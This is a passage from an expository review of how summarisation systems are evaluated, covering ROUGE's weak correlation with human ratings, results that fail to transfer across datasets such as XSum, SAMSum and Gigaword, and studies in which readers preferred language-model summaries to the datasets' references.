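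*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 metrics on seven collections of human-rated summaries. The table shows Kendall correlations between metric scores and human ratings of accuracy, meaning whether the source supports the summary. QAGS is a set of summaries that crowd workers checked sentence by sentence.

| Collection | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
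| SummEval (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| QAGS (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| QAGS (XSum) | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reddit posts | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Scientific papers | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Government reports | 0.15 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.46 |
| Patents | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The two QAGS rows are the most useful comparison because people judged the same quality in the same way. ROUGE correlates weakly but clearly with accuracy on CNN/DailyMail and not at all on XSum. This fits the idea that ROUGE correlated with accuracy on CNN/DailyMail mainly because systems copied, and also the weak correlations that Maynez and colleagues found on XSum. But each QAGS set contains the output of only one system, BART for XSum and an older one for CNN/DailyMail. The figures therefore compare summaries of different articles and cannot show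 whether ROUGE ranks systems correctly. The change of system may also explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

The other results in the table warrant more caution. The results for scientific papers and government reports come from 17 documents each. The high correlations on patents are based on at most six systems and are not statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues describe their evaluation as reference-free and do not say what text ROUGE compared the summaries with. They describe no human-written references for the patents, so ROUGE probably measures overlap with the patent itself. They suggest that copying works well on patents because exact terms matter in legal text.

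Other kinds of metric also performed unevenly across datasets. SummaC, which tests whether the source supports each sentence, reached 0.65 on SummEval and 0.70 on scientific papers, but zero on patents. A vote among three language models reached 0.84 on SummEval but only 0.40 on scientific papers. Language models used as judges also have their own biases.

GUMSum, with 12 genres, goes furthest from news. Casola and colleagues had three master's students rate four language models' summaries of its 48 texts on the same four qualities as SummEval. Every metric had weak or no correlation with the ratings of individual summaries, and extra references didn't help. The genres may not be the cause, because the models' average ratings were all between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5, which left little difference in quality for a metric to detect. Casola and colleagues point to earlier evidence that metric scores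 match human judgments less closely as summaries improve.

ROUGE-1 also correlates weakly with linguists' ratings of conversation summaries, at 0.32 on SAMSum. Together, these studies give no good reason to assume that a metric tested on CNN/DailyMail works equally well on XSum, Gigaword and SAMSum.

### Large and small gaps in ROUGE

Researchers usually defend ROUGE as a cheap way to tell much better systems from much worse ones. Deutsch and colleagues found that ROUGE rankings hardly changed when they resampled the articles in the full CNN/DailyMail test set, while human rankings based on 100 articles were noticeably less stable.

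*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) provides a good test of this defence. Annotators marked every error they found, including omissions and irrelevant material, in ten systems' summaries of 150 CNN/DailyMail articles. Each error carried a fixed penalty based on its type and the part of the sentence it affected. The human score is 100 minus the penalties, adjusted for length.

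| System | How it works | ROUGE-1 | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Rewords | 43.28 | 89.37 |
| BertSumExt | Copies sentences | 42.69 | 86.03 |
| BertSumExtAbs | Rewords | 41.87 | 81.52 |
| Lead baseline | Copies the first three sentences | 41.63 | 81.96 |
| Bottom-Up | Selects words, then rewords | 41.19 | 67.99 |
| SummaRuNNer | Copies sentences | 41.11 | 85.43 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | Copies and rewords | 39.90 | 77.80 |
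| Pointer-generator | Copies and rewords | 38.89 | 72.55 |
| TextRank | Copies sentences | 33.81 | 77.07 |
| Basic neural network | Rewords | 31.87 | 36.61 |

ROUGE-1 puts 37 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as the human scores. BART is first and the basic network last on both. ROUGE-1 matches the human order in 33 of the 37 pairs where the systems are at least one ROUGE-1 point apart, but in only four of the eight where they are closer.

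Bottom-Up and SummaRuNNer differ by only 0.08 points on ROUGE-1, but annotators found 84 errors per thousand words in Bottom-Up's summaries and 39 in SummaRuNNer's.

A large ROUGE gap can also mislead when the systems work in different ways. TextRank, which picks sentences that resemble many others in the article, scores more than seven points below Bottom-Up on ROUGE-1 but has a clearly better human score. Bhandari and colleagues similarly found that ROUGE-2 agreed well with human judgments on the best abstractive systems and on the best extractive ones, but when they mixed the two kinds, every metric agreed less with human judgments as they narrowed the comparison to the top systems.

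Most papers compare systems whose scores differ only slightly. In a survey of conference papers, Deutsch and colleagues found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. For pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement was 0.08 on SummEval and zero on Bhandari and colleagues' data. A correlation of 0.08 means that ROUGE ranked about 13 of the 24 SummEval pairs in the same order as human judges did. Deutsch and colleagues attribute most of ROUGE's good overall correlation to easy pairs that are five or ten points apart.

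Other metrics share this weakness with ROUGE. BERTScore's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth. In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020), metrics disagreed with one another when the summaries came from a narrow range of scores, whether low or high, probably because such summaries are similar and hard to rank.

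Human raters also have difficulty settling close comparisons. Liu and colleagues estimated that when two systems are one to two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, a human evaluation with 100 articles would detect a real difference about 20% of the time, and one with 500 articles about half the time. Evaluations in recent papers typically used 50 to 100 articles. Some of the near-zero correlation for close pairs may therefore reflect noise in the human ratings, and Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they had few such pairs.

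They still see some value in small gains. A single half-point gain is weak evidence that a system is better, but if scores keep rising over several years, the summaries have probably improved.

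## Why results on one dataset often fail to hold on another

A summarisation result can fail to carry over in three ways. Scores on two datasets may not be comparable, so a score of 45 could be good on one and poor on the other. Two systems may rank in the opposite order when researchers train and test both on a different dataset. A system trained on one dataset may write poor summaries of texts from another. Only the third is about how well a trained system handles texts from another dataset. Score levels can differ when nothing is wrong with the system, and rankings can change even when both systems are retrained on the new dataset.

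### Scores that are not comparable

Zhang and colleagues tested one training method, Momentum Calibration (MoCa), on all four datasets. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model (PEGASUS for XSum, BART for the rest) by continuing its training on pairs from that dataset. A slowly updated copy of the model then wrote 16 candidate summaries of each training source. They ranked these by ROUGE and trained the model further to give the higher-ranked candidates higher probabilities.

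| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum | Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, ordinary fine-tuning → MoCa | 44.22 → 48.88 | 47.14 → 49.32 | 53.42 → 55.13 | 39.12 → 39.63 |
| ROUGE-2, ordinary fine-tuning → MoCa | 21.22 → 24.94 | 24.53 → 25.91 | 28.14 → 30.57 | 20.06 → 20.57 |
| ROUGE-L, ordinary fine-tuning → MoCa | 41.01 → 45.76 | 39.31 → 41.47 | 49.03 → 50.88 | 36.37 → 36.78 |
| Source length ÷ reference length | 14 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
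| Novel words in the reference | 17% | 36% | 33% | about 54% |

The length ratio for SAMSum comes from *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022), which reports 124 words per chat and 23 per summary.

MoCa scores 15 points higher on SAMSum chats than on Gigaword headlines, but this doesn't show that it summarises chats better, because the chat summaries are easier to match. A SAMSum chat is only about five times as long as its summary, so a system has little text to choose from, and the speakers' names are easy matches. Gigaword sources are even shorter, but more than half of the words in a headline don't appear in the source. Headlines also leave out many of the small words, such as "the", that match by chance in longer texts.

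Systems score well on XSum although its sources are long and its summaries contain many novel words, probably because they learn how BBC introductions are usually written. With ordinary fine-tuning, systems score 31 points above the lead baseline on XSum and 21 points above the longest-messages baseline on SAMSum, but only four points above the lead baseline on CNN/DailyMail.

The ranking of the datasets by score also depends on the ROUGE measure. After ordinary fine-tuning, scores on XSum are three points higher than on CNN/DailyMail for ROUGE-1 but almost two points lower for ROUGE-L. This is probably because the sentence-by-sentence version of ROUGE-L pools matches from the whole summary, which raises the score only when a summary has several sentences.

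Score levels vary just as much within news. In *DomainSum*, Yuan and Zhang (2024) fine-tuned BART separately on 10,000 article-summary pairs from each of five publishers. Their ROUGE score, the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, was 55.05 for Fox News and 20.05 for the *Washington Post*. Across the five publishers, average scores closely tracked the share of each summary that also occurs in the article. When they instead divided CNN's articles by topic, such as soccer or crime, BART's scores ranged only from 27.56 to 31.50.

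Gains, like absolute scores, are hard to compare across datasets. MoCa improves ROUGE-1 over ordinary fine-tuning by 4.7 points on CNN/DailyMail but by 0.5 on Gigaword. One possible reason is that 16 versions of an eight-word headline differ less from each other than 16 versions of a 50-word summary, so the method has less variation to learn from.

### Rankings that change

See and colleagues added a mechanism called coverage to their pointer-generator network to stop it from repeating itself. Coverage raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 36.44 to 39.53. When Narayan and colleagues trained the same network on XSum, coverage lowered ROUGE-1 from 29.70 to 28.10 and ROUGE-2 from 9.21 to 8.02. They consider coverage basically redundant on XSum because repetition is mainly a problem in summaries of several sentences.

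This explains why coverage doesn't help on XSum, but not why it lowers scores. Perhaps a one-sentence summary sometimes has to draw on the same passage twice, for a name and then for what that person did. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CDEvalSumm*, suggest that XSum references contain too little repetition for the network to learn how to use coverage. They retrained both versions and got the same reversal. Coverage raised the score by 2.9 points on CNN/DailyMail and lowered it by 0.8 on XSum. It also helped on medical papers and patents and made no difference on Reddit posts.

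Chen and colleagues trained 11 systems on each of these five datasets. ROUGE-1 ranks only 28 of the 55 pairs of systems in the same order on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, about as many as expected by chance. But nearly all the disagreement comes from pairs in which one system copies whole sentences and the other rewords.

| Pairs compared | Same order on both datasets |
|---|---|
| Two systems that copy sentences | 10 of 10 |
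| Two systems that reword | 12 of 15 |
| One of each | 6 of 30 |

A system that copies one sentence from an XSum article can't score above about 30, even if it picks the best one, so even a weak rewording system can beat it. Similar systems mostly kept the same order on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Among the rewording systems, three pairs changed order. One of these pairs was only 0.05 points apart on CNN/DailyMail, and all three involved versions of the pointer-generator or a system of similar strength.

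Smaller design choices can also help on one dataset and hurt on another. Zhang and colleagues tried giving more weight to the later words of each candidate summary when comparing candidates. In a version of their method with fixed candidates, this raised ROUGE-1 on SAMSum from 53.74 to 55.07 but lowered it on CNN/DailyMail from 48.31 to 45.79. They therefore use the extra weight only on datasets where the model gets worse at predicting words towards the end of a summary.

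Ravaut and colleagues had a 2023 version of ChatGPT write 20 summaries of each source, then picked one using a formula that combines overlap with the source, variety of wording and closeness to the dataset's usual summary length. They set the formula's weights to favour summaries that resemble the first three sentences of the source. Compared with taking ChatGPT's first answer, this raised ROUGE-1 from 40.79 to 42.05 on CNN/DailyMail and from 40.82 to 42.57 on SAMSum, but lowered it from 30.48 to 27.97 on XSum. They suggest that XSum's references are too unlike sentences from its articles for the method to work.

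The benefit of a larger model also varies between datasets. ST-MoE, which has 268 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), has a ROUGE-2 of 21.7 on CNN/DailyMail, only half a point above a 400-million-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way. On XSum, it leads a 568-million-parameter model by 2.6 points. A larger model can probably supply more of the names and dates that BBC journalists add, though the models also differ in other ways.

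Some rankings do hold on all four datasets. On ROUGE-1, MoCa beats BRIO, a similar method whose candidate summaries stay fixed during training, and BRIO beats ordinary fine-tuning. However, both methods train a model directly towards higher ROUGE, so consistent gains in ROUGE are weak evidence that the summaries became better.

### Trained systems on unfamiliar texts

Chen and colleagues also tested each trained system on the four datasets it had not seen. For every system this gives a grid of 25 scores, where Uᵢⱼ is the ROUGE of the version trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j. They summarise the grid with two averages over its N × N cells:

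stiffness = (1 ÷ N²) × Σ Uᵢⱼ

stableness = (1 ÷ N²) × Σ (Uᵢⱼ ÷ Uⱼⱼ) × 100%

Stiffness is the average of all the scores. Stableness compares each score with what the same kind of system gets on that test set when trained on data from the same dataset. In their two-dataset example, system A scores 48 and 45 when tested on the dataset it was trained on, and 40 and 41 when tested on the other one. System B scores 61 and 69 on the dataset it was trained on, and 43 and 46 on the other. B has higher stiffness (55 against 44), but A has higher stableness (94% against 84%).

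Both averages include scores from systems tested on the dataset they were trained on. The table therefore also gives separate averages, calculated from the published scores, for testing on the same dataset and on a different one.

| System | How it works | ROUGE-1 on own dataset | ROUGE-1 on the other four | Stiffness | Stableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-match | Copies sentences, pre-trained | 34.9 | 31.6 | 32.3 | 92% |
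| BERT extractor | Copies sentences, pre-trained | 32.2 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 89% |
| Transformer extractor | Copies sentences | 29.1 | 27.7 | 28.0 | 99% |
| BART | Rewords, pre-trained | 42.9 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 74% |
| BERT-to-Transformer | Rewords, partly pre-trained | 37.4 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 63% |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | Copies and rewords | 32.2 | 20.5 | 22.8 | 71% |
| Transformer | Rewords | 32.5 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 62% |

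BART, which rewords the text, scores eight points higher than BERT-match, which copies sentences from it, when both are tested on the dataset they were trained on. On other datasets, BART scores almost three points lower. Chen and colleagues call rewording systems other than BART "extremely brittle". A copied sentence is readable and contains words related to the text's subject in any dataset, but a rewording system also has to choose its own words, which it learned to do from one publisher.

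High stableness can also mean that a system has learned very little. The Transformer extractor keeps 99% of its score across datasets, but even when trained on XSum it scores 15.74 there, slightly below the 16.38 reported for copying the first sentence. A system that mostly copies opening sentences loses little when tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

Training data can change which of two systems scores higher, even when both started from BERT. After training on XSum, BERT-to-Transformer scores 17 points higher than the BERT extractor on XSum, but 13 points lower on CNN/DailyMail and 18 points lower on medical papers.

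A fall in ROUGE doesn't always mean a fall in accuracy. Chen and colleagues used FactCC to estimate the share of summary sentences that the source supports. On XSum articles, this was 24.7% for BART trained on XSum and 77.9% for BART trained on CNN/DailyMail. The XSum-trained model reached only 35.5% on CNN/DailyMail articles, so it still added unsupported facts there. FactCC makes mistakes, and in one case it marked as unsupported 44% of the sentences that a system had copied word for word from patents. But it accepted most copied sentences on XSum, so its errors are unlikely to explain the 53-point gap between the two models there.

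That study doesn't cover SAMSum or Gigaword. Ravaut and colleagues included SAMSum when they trained PEGASUS on one dataset and tested it on another. Their other datasets were CNN/DailyMail, XSum and WikiHow, a collection of instructional articles. PEGASUS learned during pre-training to reproduce important sentences removed from documents, so it can attempt a summary without any fine-tuning. Its score without fine-tuning is a baseline for judging whether training on another dataset helped or hurt. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores.

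| PEGASUS fine-tuned on | Tested on CNN/DailyMail | Tested on XSum | Tested on WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.47 | 18.77 | 25.49 |
| CNN/DailyMail | – | 21.18 | 24.53 |
| XSum | 23.10 | – | 15.32 |
| SAMSum | 36.40 | 24.30 | 22.17 |
| WikiHow | 27.55 | 28.05 | – |

Training on any of the other datasets raised PEGASUS's score on XSum, but none brought it near the 47.21 it reaches after training on XSum itself. On CNN/DailyMail, training on SAMSum's chats raised the score slightly, while training on XSum's BBC news lowered it by 12 points. On SAMSum, training on CNN/DailyMail raised the score from 26.64 to 31.03, still below the 32.46 for copying the three longest messages.

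Training on XSum may do damage by making summaries too short, although SAMSum summaries also average 23 words and training on them did no harm. A system trained on XSum learns to write one sentence of about 23 words, while Ravaut and colleagues count 55 words in the average CNN/DailyMail reference. Even if all 23 words matched, F1 would be only 2 × 23 ÷ (23 + 55), or 0.59. PEGASUS may have learned from SAMSum to write more when the source is longer. It may also have kept more of its earlier behaviour because SAMSum has far fewer training pairs than XSum.

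The formula for choosing among 20 summaries recovered some of the loss, raising the XSum-trained PEGASUS from 23.10 to 26.60 on CNN/DailyMail. Three graduate students compared the formula's choices with the summaries PEGASUS had ranked first for 50 articles. On average, they found the formula's choice more informative for 24 articles and the first-ranked summary more informative for about six, with the rest tied. So PEGASUS could write better summaries of unfamiliar articles than the ones it ranked first.

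Learned length also explains why Nallapati and colleagues had to make their Gigaword systems write 30 words for the DUC test. Without tuning, the systems wrote headlines of about eight words, close to the Gigaword average. An eight-word summary can recall at most 73% of an 11-word DUC reference. With the length changed and no training on DUC data, their best system scored 28.61 on ROUGE-1, slightly above ABS+, which Rush and colleagues had tuned on the previous DUC test. What the systems had learned about wording and selection evidently transferred between the two news headline tasks once the length was right.

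Mixing two datasets in training can also help one system and hurt another. Gliwa and colleagues trained several systems on SAMSum alone and on SAMSum plus CNN/DailyMail, then tested them on chats.

| System | ROUGE-1 after training on chats | After training on news and chats |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 36.62 | 41.91 |
| DynamicConv | 33.79 | 40.66 |
| DynamicConv with GPT-2 | 41.79 | 44.69 |
| Fast Abs RL | 40.96 | 41.03 |
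| Pointer-generator | 38.55 | 35.04 |

The pointer-generator beats the Transformer by two points after training on chats alone but loses to it by seven after training on chats and news together. The paper doesn't explain this. News outnumbers chats by almost 20 to one in the mixture. The Transformer and DynamicConv were weak after training on 14,732 chats and probably needed more text of any kind to learn to write English sentences. The pointer-generator already did fairly well with the chats, so it may have had less to gain from the news and more to lose by imitating the style of news highlights. Adding news lowered its score by 3.5 points, or by 2.8 when the boundaries between messages were marked.

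### Subject matter, length and style

When a system moves from BBC news to chats, the subject matter, the form of the source and the expected summary all change at once. A few studies have tried to vary them separately.

Fabbri, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Zero and Few-Shot Abstractive Summarization with Intermediate Fine-tuning and Data Augmentation*, made artificial training data from Wikipedia, using the first few sentences of an article as the summary and the sentences after them as the source. They kept only the pairs in which copying from the source would score about as well as it does on the target dataset. Fine-tuning BART on these pairs taught it roughly how long the summaries should be and how much to copy, without showing it any news articles with their real summaries.

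They varied these settings one at a time and measured ROUGE-1 on validation data:

| Change to the Wikipedia training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Matched for amount of copying | 40.14 | 27.60 |
| Not matched | 39.11 | 22.78 |
| Summaries of one sentence | 37.45 | 27.60 |
| Summaries of three sentences | 40.14 | 27.98 |

Getting the amount of copying right raised scores by nearly five points on XSum and one point on CNN/DailyMail. The right summary length added 2.7 points on CNN/DailyMail but almost nothing on XSum. Moving the most relevant sentences to the front of each source, to imitate lead bias, added another 0.4 points on CNN/DailyMail. A faster training schedule later raised the XSum score to about 31.8.

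They also tested whether matching the subject matter would help more, by making artificial pairs from the target datasets' own articles instead of Wikipedia. ROUGE-1 fell from 39.11 to 38.08 on CNN/DailyMail and from 31.85 to 25.83 on XSum. The test isn't quite clean, because XSum articles have already lost their opening sentence. The next sentence often makes a poor summary of the rest, and removing it leaves even less context.

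In transfers among CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Reddit posts and patents, the best training data for each news dataset was Reddit, not the other news dataset. BART trained on Reddit scored 36.81 on CNN/DailyMail and 24.04 on XSum. If subject matter were the main obstacle, training on one news dataset should have worked better for the other than training on personal stories from a discussion forum.

On XSum, the Wikipedia method scored about 13 ROUGE points below BART trained on XSum. Some of that gap probably comes from BBC phrasing and background facts, which Wikipedia couldn't teach. The difference was smaller in human ratings. Two annotators rated summaries of 50 XSum articles from 1 to 5 for relevance, and the version trained only on Wikipedia averaged 3.75, compared with 4.11 for full training on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, the Wikipedia version averaged 4.37 and full training 4.31, a difference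 that is not statistically significant. Most of the ROUGE gain from full training on CNN/DailyMail was therefore of little value to these annotators.

*He Said, She Said* (2022) tested how the form of the source affects results by using a model to rewrite SAMSum messages in the third person, which kept the events the same but made the chats read more like news reports. An extractive system trained only on CNN/DailyMail scored higher on the rewritten chats than a system trained on all of SAMSum did on the original ones. The rewriting model needed only 545 training chats.

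This suggests that the pronouns "I" and "you" were a larger obstacle than topics such as gossip and dinner plans. But the news system also selected more messages, and the paper warns that the extra length may have inflated its scores. SAMSum's references are also in the third person, so rewritten messages would match them better whichever system selected them.

Yuan and Zhang compared the effects of changing genre, publisher and topic between training and testing. For genre, they trained BART and Llama 3.1 8B on CNN/DailyMail and tested them on other genres, including SAMSum chats and medical papers. For publisher, they trained the models on CNN and tested them on other news publishers. For topic, they trained them on soccer stories and tested them on other topics in CNN's news. Changing genre hurt performance most, and changing topic hurt it least.

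The order is plausible, but the design partly guarantees it, because a new genre also brings new topics, lengths and writers, while the topic test keeps the same publisher. The topic result is the most informative because it shows that systems can cope with unfamiliar subjects when the house style doesn't change. The earlier *Exploring Domain Shift in Extractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports large drops between domains even for systems that only select sentences from the source text.

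### Large language models

A large language model can summarise without training on any of these datasets. It then carries over no style from another dataset, but it also hasn't learned the style of the references used to score it. ChatGPT's first answers in Ravaut and colleagues' test scored 40.79 on CNN/DailyMail, 30.48 on XSum and 40.82 on SAMSum. Zhang and colleagues' much smaller fine-tuned models scored about 3, 17 and 13 points higher, respectively. The gap is largest on XSum, where the references follow the most distinctive conventions.

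Yuan and Zhang tested how much of this a model can pick up from the prompt. They gave GPT-4o mini either the source alone or the source with two example pairs from the dataset. Adding the examples raised its combined ROUGE score on SAMSum from 25.01 to 29.84 but lowered it by 0.07 on CNN/DailyMail.

 

A model can learn almost nothing about the subject of the next chat from two example chats, but they do show it how short the summary should be and how to report who said what. Even with the examples, GPT-4o mini scored well below the 37.61 of BART fine-tuned on 10,000 SAMSum pairs.

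Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes (2025), in *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, tested whether training a language model in one field helps in another. They trained adapters, small sets of extra values added to a model that is otherwise left unchanged, for Llama 3 8B. The training data came from 14 scientific, medical, legal and news datasets, including CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with 1,000 text-summary pairs from each. They tested the model on 100 new texts from each field.

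The table shows the best ROUGE score in each category, again as a geometric mean. For the other fields, the paper reports results only for merged adapters, each of which combines two or three adapters.

| Test texts | Single adapter, same field | Merged adapters, same field | Merged adapters, other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 27.5 | 17.0 | 19.7 |
| Medical | 28.6 | 27.6 | 24.2 |
| Legal | 24.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
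| News | 29.8 | 18.7 | 24.4 |

Single adapters from the same field are clearly best, and Afzal and colleagues recommend them. But merging adapters lowers scores by itself. Among merged adapters, those from other fields score higher than those from the same field on three of the four test sets. The results therefore don't show that a change of field caused the lower scores.

The team also limited outputs to 256 tokens, while the legal references average 906. Even if every output token matched, F1 could not exceed about 44%, so the legal scores are weak evidence of how well any adapter suits legal text.

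They also asked two experts in each field to compare summaries of 25 texts. The experts preferred summaries from adapters trained on other fields to those from the unadapted model in only 2% of scientific cases, 10% of legal, 16% of news and 18% of medical. Training on other fields, or merging the resulting adapters, seems to have made the model worse.

Llama 3 8B is small and old by 2026 standards, and stronger models may vary less between kinds of text. GPT-5 varied less in Zhou, Li and colleagues' conversation tests, but most of the other models missed far more in meetings than in everyday chats, so their results on chats did not predict their results on meetings well.

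### Whether progress carries over to real tasks

Ehud Reiter, who works on text generation, thinks the field has been testing the wrong thing. In *Summarisation datasets should contain summaries!*, he argues that CNN/DailyMail's highlights exist mainly to get people to read the article, and that an XSum reference is part of the article, not a summary of it. In his example, the reference attributes flooding in Scotland to Storm Frank, which the rest of the article never mentions. He has not heard journalists ask for software to write opening sentences, and says they usually want help with the boring details and are keen to write the opening themselves.

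Reiter accepts that work on these datasets may lead to methods that also work on real summarisation tasks, but he argues that researchers have to show this with evidence other than good results on the same datasets. Until they do, he thinks they should describe their systems as writing highlights or lead sentences.

His example of a real task is writing up medical consultations. A program drafts a summary of what the doctor and patient said, and a clinician checks and edits it before it goes into the patient's record. Real consultations are confidential, so his PhD student Francesco Moramarco and colleagues had actors hold mock consultations with doctors. Their dataset, PriMock57, contains the consultations, summaries and doctors' evaluations. Few researchers use it. It is small and full of specialised language, and only clinicians can judge the results properly, so it is a poor basis for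 publicly ranking systems.

His claim that the references are not summaries is too strong as a description of their content. Hasan and colleagues' raters found that the great majority of references in both datasets conveyed what the article was about, and a text written to attract readers can still summarise. But the demand for evidence applies whether or not the references count as summaries. A BBC introduction may summarise a story well and still teach a system to add facts from outside the source, which would be dangerous in a medical record.

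There is some evidence that training on one dataset helps on another. Training on CNN/DailyMail improved PEGASUS on chats by more than four points, and adding news to the training data improved several of Gliwa and colleagues' systems by three to seven points. Nallapati and colleagues' headline systems did well on DUC without further training. These results show that some of what systems learn is not specific to one publisher.

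However, all of these results are ROUGE scores on invented chats or short headlines, so they don't show that a system became more useful to someone who needed a summary. Afzal and colleagues' comparison comes closer because licensed physicians judged the medical summaries. They mostly did not prefer the model trained on other fields. That test used research articles and merged adapters, so its result may not hold for consultations. A direct test would give clinicians drafts from the same model with and without training on news summaries, and count the errors they had to correct.

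## Systems that people prefer to the references, and scoring by language models

Scoring a summary by its resemblance to a reference makes sense only if the reference is at least as good as the summary. From about 2022, news references often did not meet this condition. Readers preferred summaries from large language models to those from trained systems with much higher ROUGE scores, and they rated many machine summaries above the references. Researchers also began to use language models as graders, which can score summaries without a reference but make mistakes of their own.

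### How readers rate the references

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected summaries of 100 articles from each of the CNN/DailyMail and XSum validation sets. The summaries came from ten language models of the early 2020s and from BRIO and PEGASUS, fine-tuned on each dataset. Some language models got only an instruction to summarise the article in three sentences, or in one for XSum. Others also got five example articles with their references.

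Three crowd workers rated each summary's coherence and relevance from 1 to 5 and judged whether it was faithful to the article. The table shows how often they judged summaries faithful, then the coherence and relevance scores. Instruct Davinci is a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions.

| Summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 84% / 3.20 / 3.94 | 37% / 4.13 / 3.00 |
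| BRIO | 94% / 3.94 / 4.40 | 58% / 4.68 / 3.89 |
| PEGASUS | 97% / 3.93 / 4.38 | 57% / 4.73 / 3.85 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 76% / 2.65 / 3.50 | 80% / 2.78 / 3.52 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 99% / 3.95 / 4.34 | 69% / 4.69 / 4.03 |
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 99% / 4.15 / 4.60 | 97% / 4.41 / 4.28 |
| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 98% / 4.13 / 4.49 | 77% / 4.83 / 4.33 |

In the full results, 13 of the 18 sets of machine summaries for CNN/DailyMail and 12 of the 17 for XSum beat the references on all three qualities. Most of the others came from GPT-3 models without instruction training, which often did not follow the request. Instruction training mattered more than size. The smallest instruction-trained model scored 4.02 for coherence on CNN/DailyMail, far above a plain GPT-3 with 500 times as many parameters.

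The 37% for XSum is low partly because these articles apparently lacked their opening sentence, as XSum articles usually do, so any fact found only in that sentence counted against the reference. In 2018, Narayan and colleagues' readers preferred the XSum references to every system, but those systems were much weaker.

Five examples were enough to make Instruct Davinci reproduce some of the references' faults. On XSum, the examples lowered its share of faithful ratings from 97% to 77%, although its coherence rose. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references are more faithful, the examples made almost no difference.

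In an example from the 2023 preprint of the same paper, a faulty summary gets a higher ROUGE score than an accurate one. The source is a Daily Mail article about a £140,000 Hermes handbag. The reference starts with an unnamed "rare tote" and mentions Hermes only at the end, as a brand with two famous fans. GPT-3 copied much of the same wording, but wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world and finished with an irrelevant question. Instruct Davinci wrote a plain, accurate summary. Without stemming, GPT-3's summary scores 44 on ROUGE-1 and Instruct Davinci's scores 18.

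Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues then compared automatic metrics with the ratings of faithfulness, coherence and relevance. The table shows the system-level Kendall correlations. Without using a reference, QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the source.

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 / 0.48 / 0.72 | −0.27 / 0.71 / 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 / 0.47 / 0.70 | −0.23 / 0.70 / 0.30 |
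| BLEURT | 0.56 / 0.62 / 0.81 | −0.08 / 0.67 / 0.41 |
| QAFactEval | 0.64 / 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.16 / 0.37 |

Reference-based metrics did best on the qualities that the references have. XSum references are coherent but rarely faithful. On that dataset, ROUGE-L predicted coherence well but ranked more pairs of systems incorrectly than correctly for faithfulness.

Despite its 0.72 for relevance on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L consistently ranked the fine-tuned systems above language models that readers rated higher. It was more useful for comparing language models with one another. When two of them differed by more than five points, readers usually saw a difference too.

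### Summaries written for the purpose

These ratings show that the datasets' references are poor as general news summaries, but not that the models write better than people, because the journalists who wrote the references were writing highlights and introductions. To test that, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Three writers summarised each article, and the XSum articles had their opening sentences restored.

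Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of the new summaries faithful and gave them 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. The corresponding figures were 98%, 4.26 and 4.40 for Instruct Davinci, and 64%, 3.59 and 3.45 for the original references. Most of the gap between human-written summaries and the model's therefore disappeared when the human writers had the same task as the model.

A separate panel compared 100 pairs of summaries, each pair containing one by a freelancer and one by Instruct Davinci. The freelancers' summaries averaged 53 words and the model's 52. Overall, the panel liked both equally, but its members hardly agreed with one another (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance), because some consistently preferred the freelancers and others the model.

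The model copied fragments about six times as long as those the freelancers copied (a density of 12.1 against 2.07). One panel member had also written summaries for the study, mostly in new wording, but chose the model's more copied version 57% of the time. People can evidently prefer to read summaries unlike the ones they write, which is a problem for any method that treats human writing as the target.

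The new summaries also made ROUGE more useful. On XSum, ROUGE-L correlated negatively with faithfulness when scored against the BBC sentences, but clearly positively when scored against the freelancers' summaries. This is probably mostly because the freelancers' summaries were more accurate, although having several references per article may also have helped.

### Why trained systems had the higher ROUGE

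An earlier study, *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), compared three systems on 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all published in 2022. Instruct Davinci, called GPT-3 in the paper, was given only an instruction to write three sentences for CNN or one for the BBC. BRIO had been fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail or XSum. T0 had been trained on data for many tasks, including both datasets.

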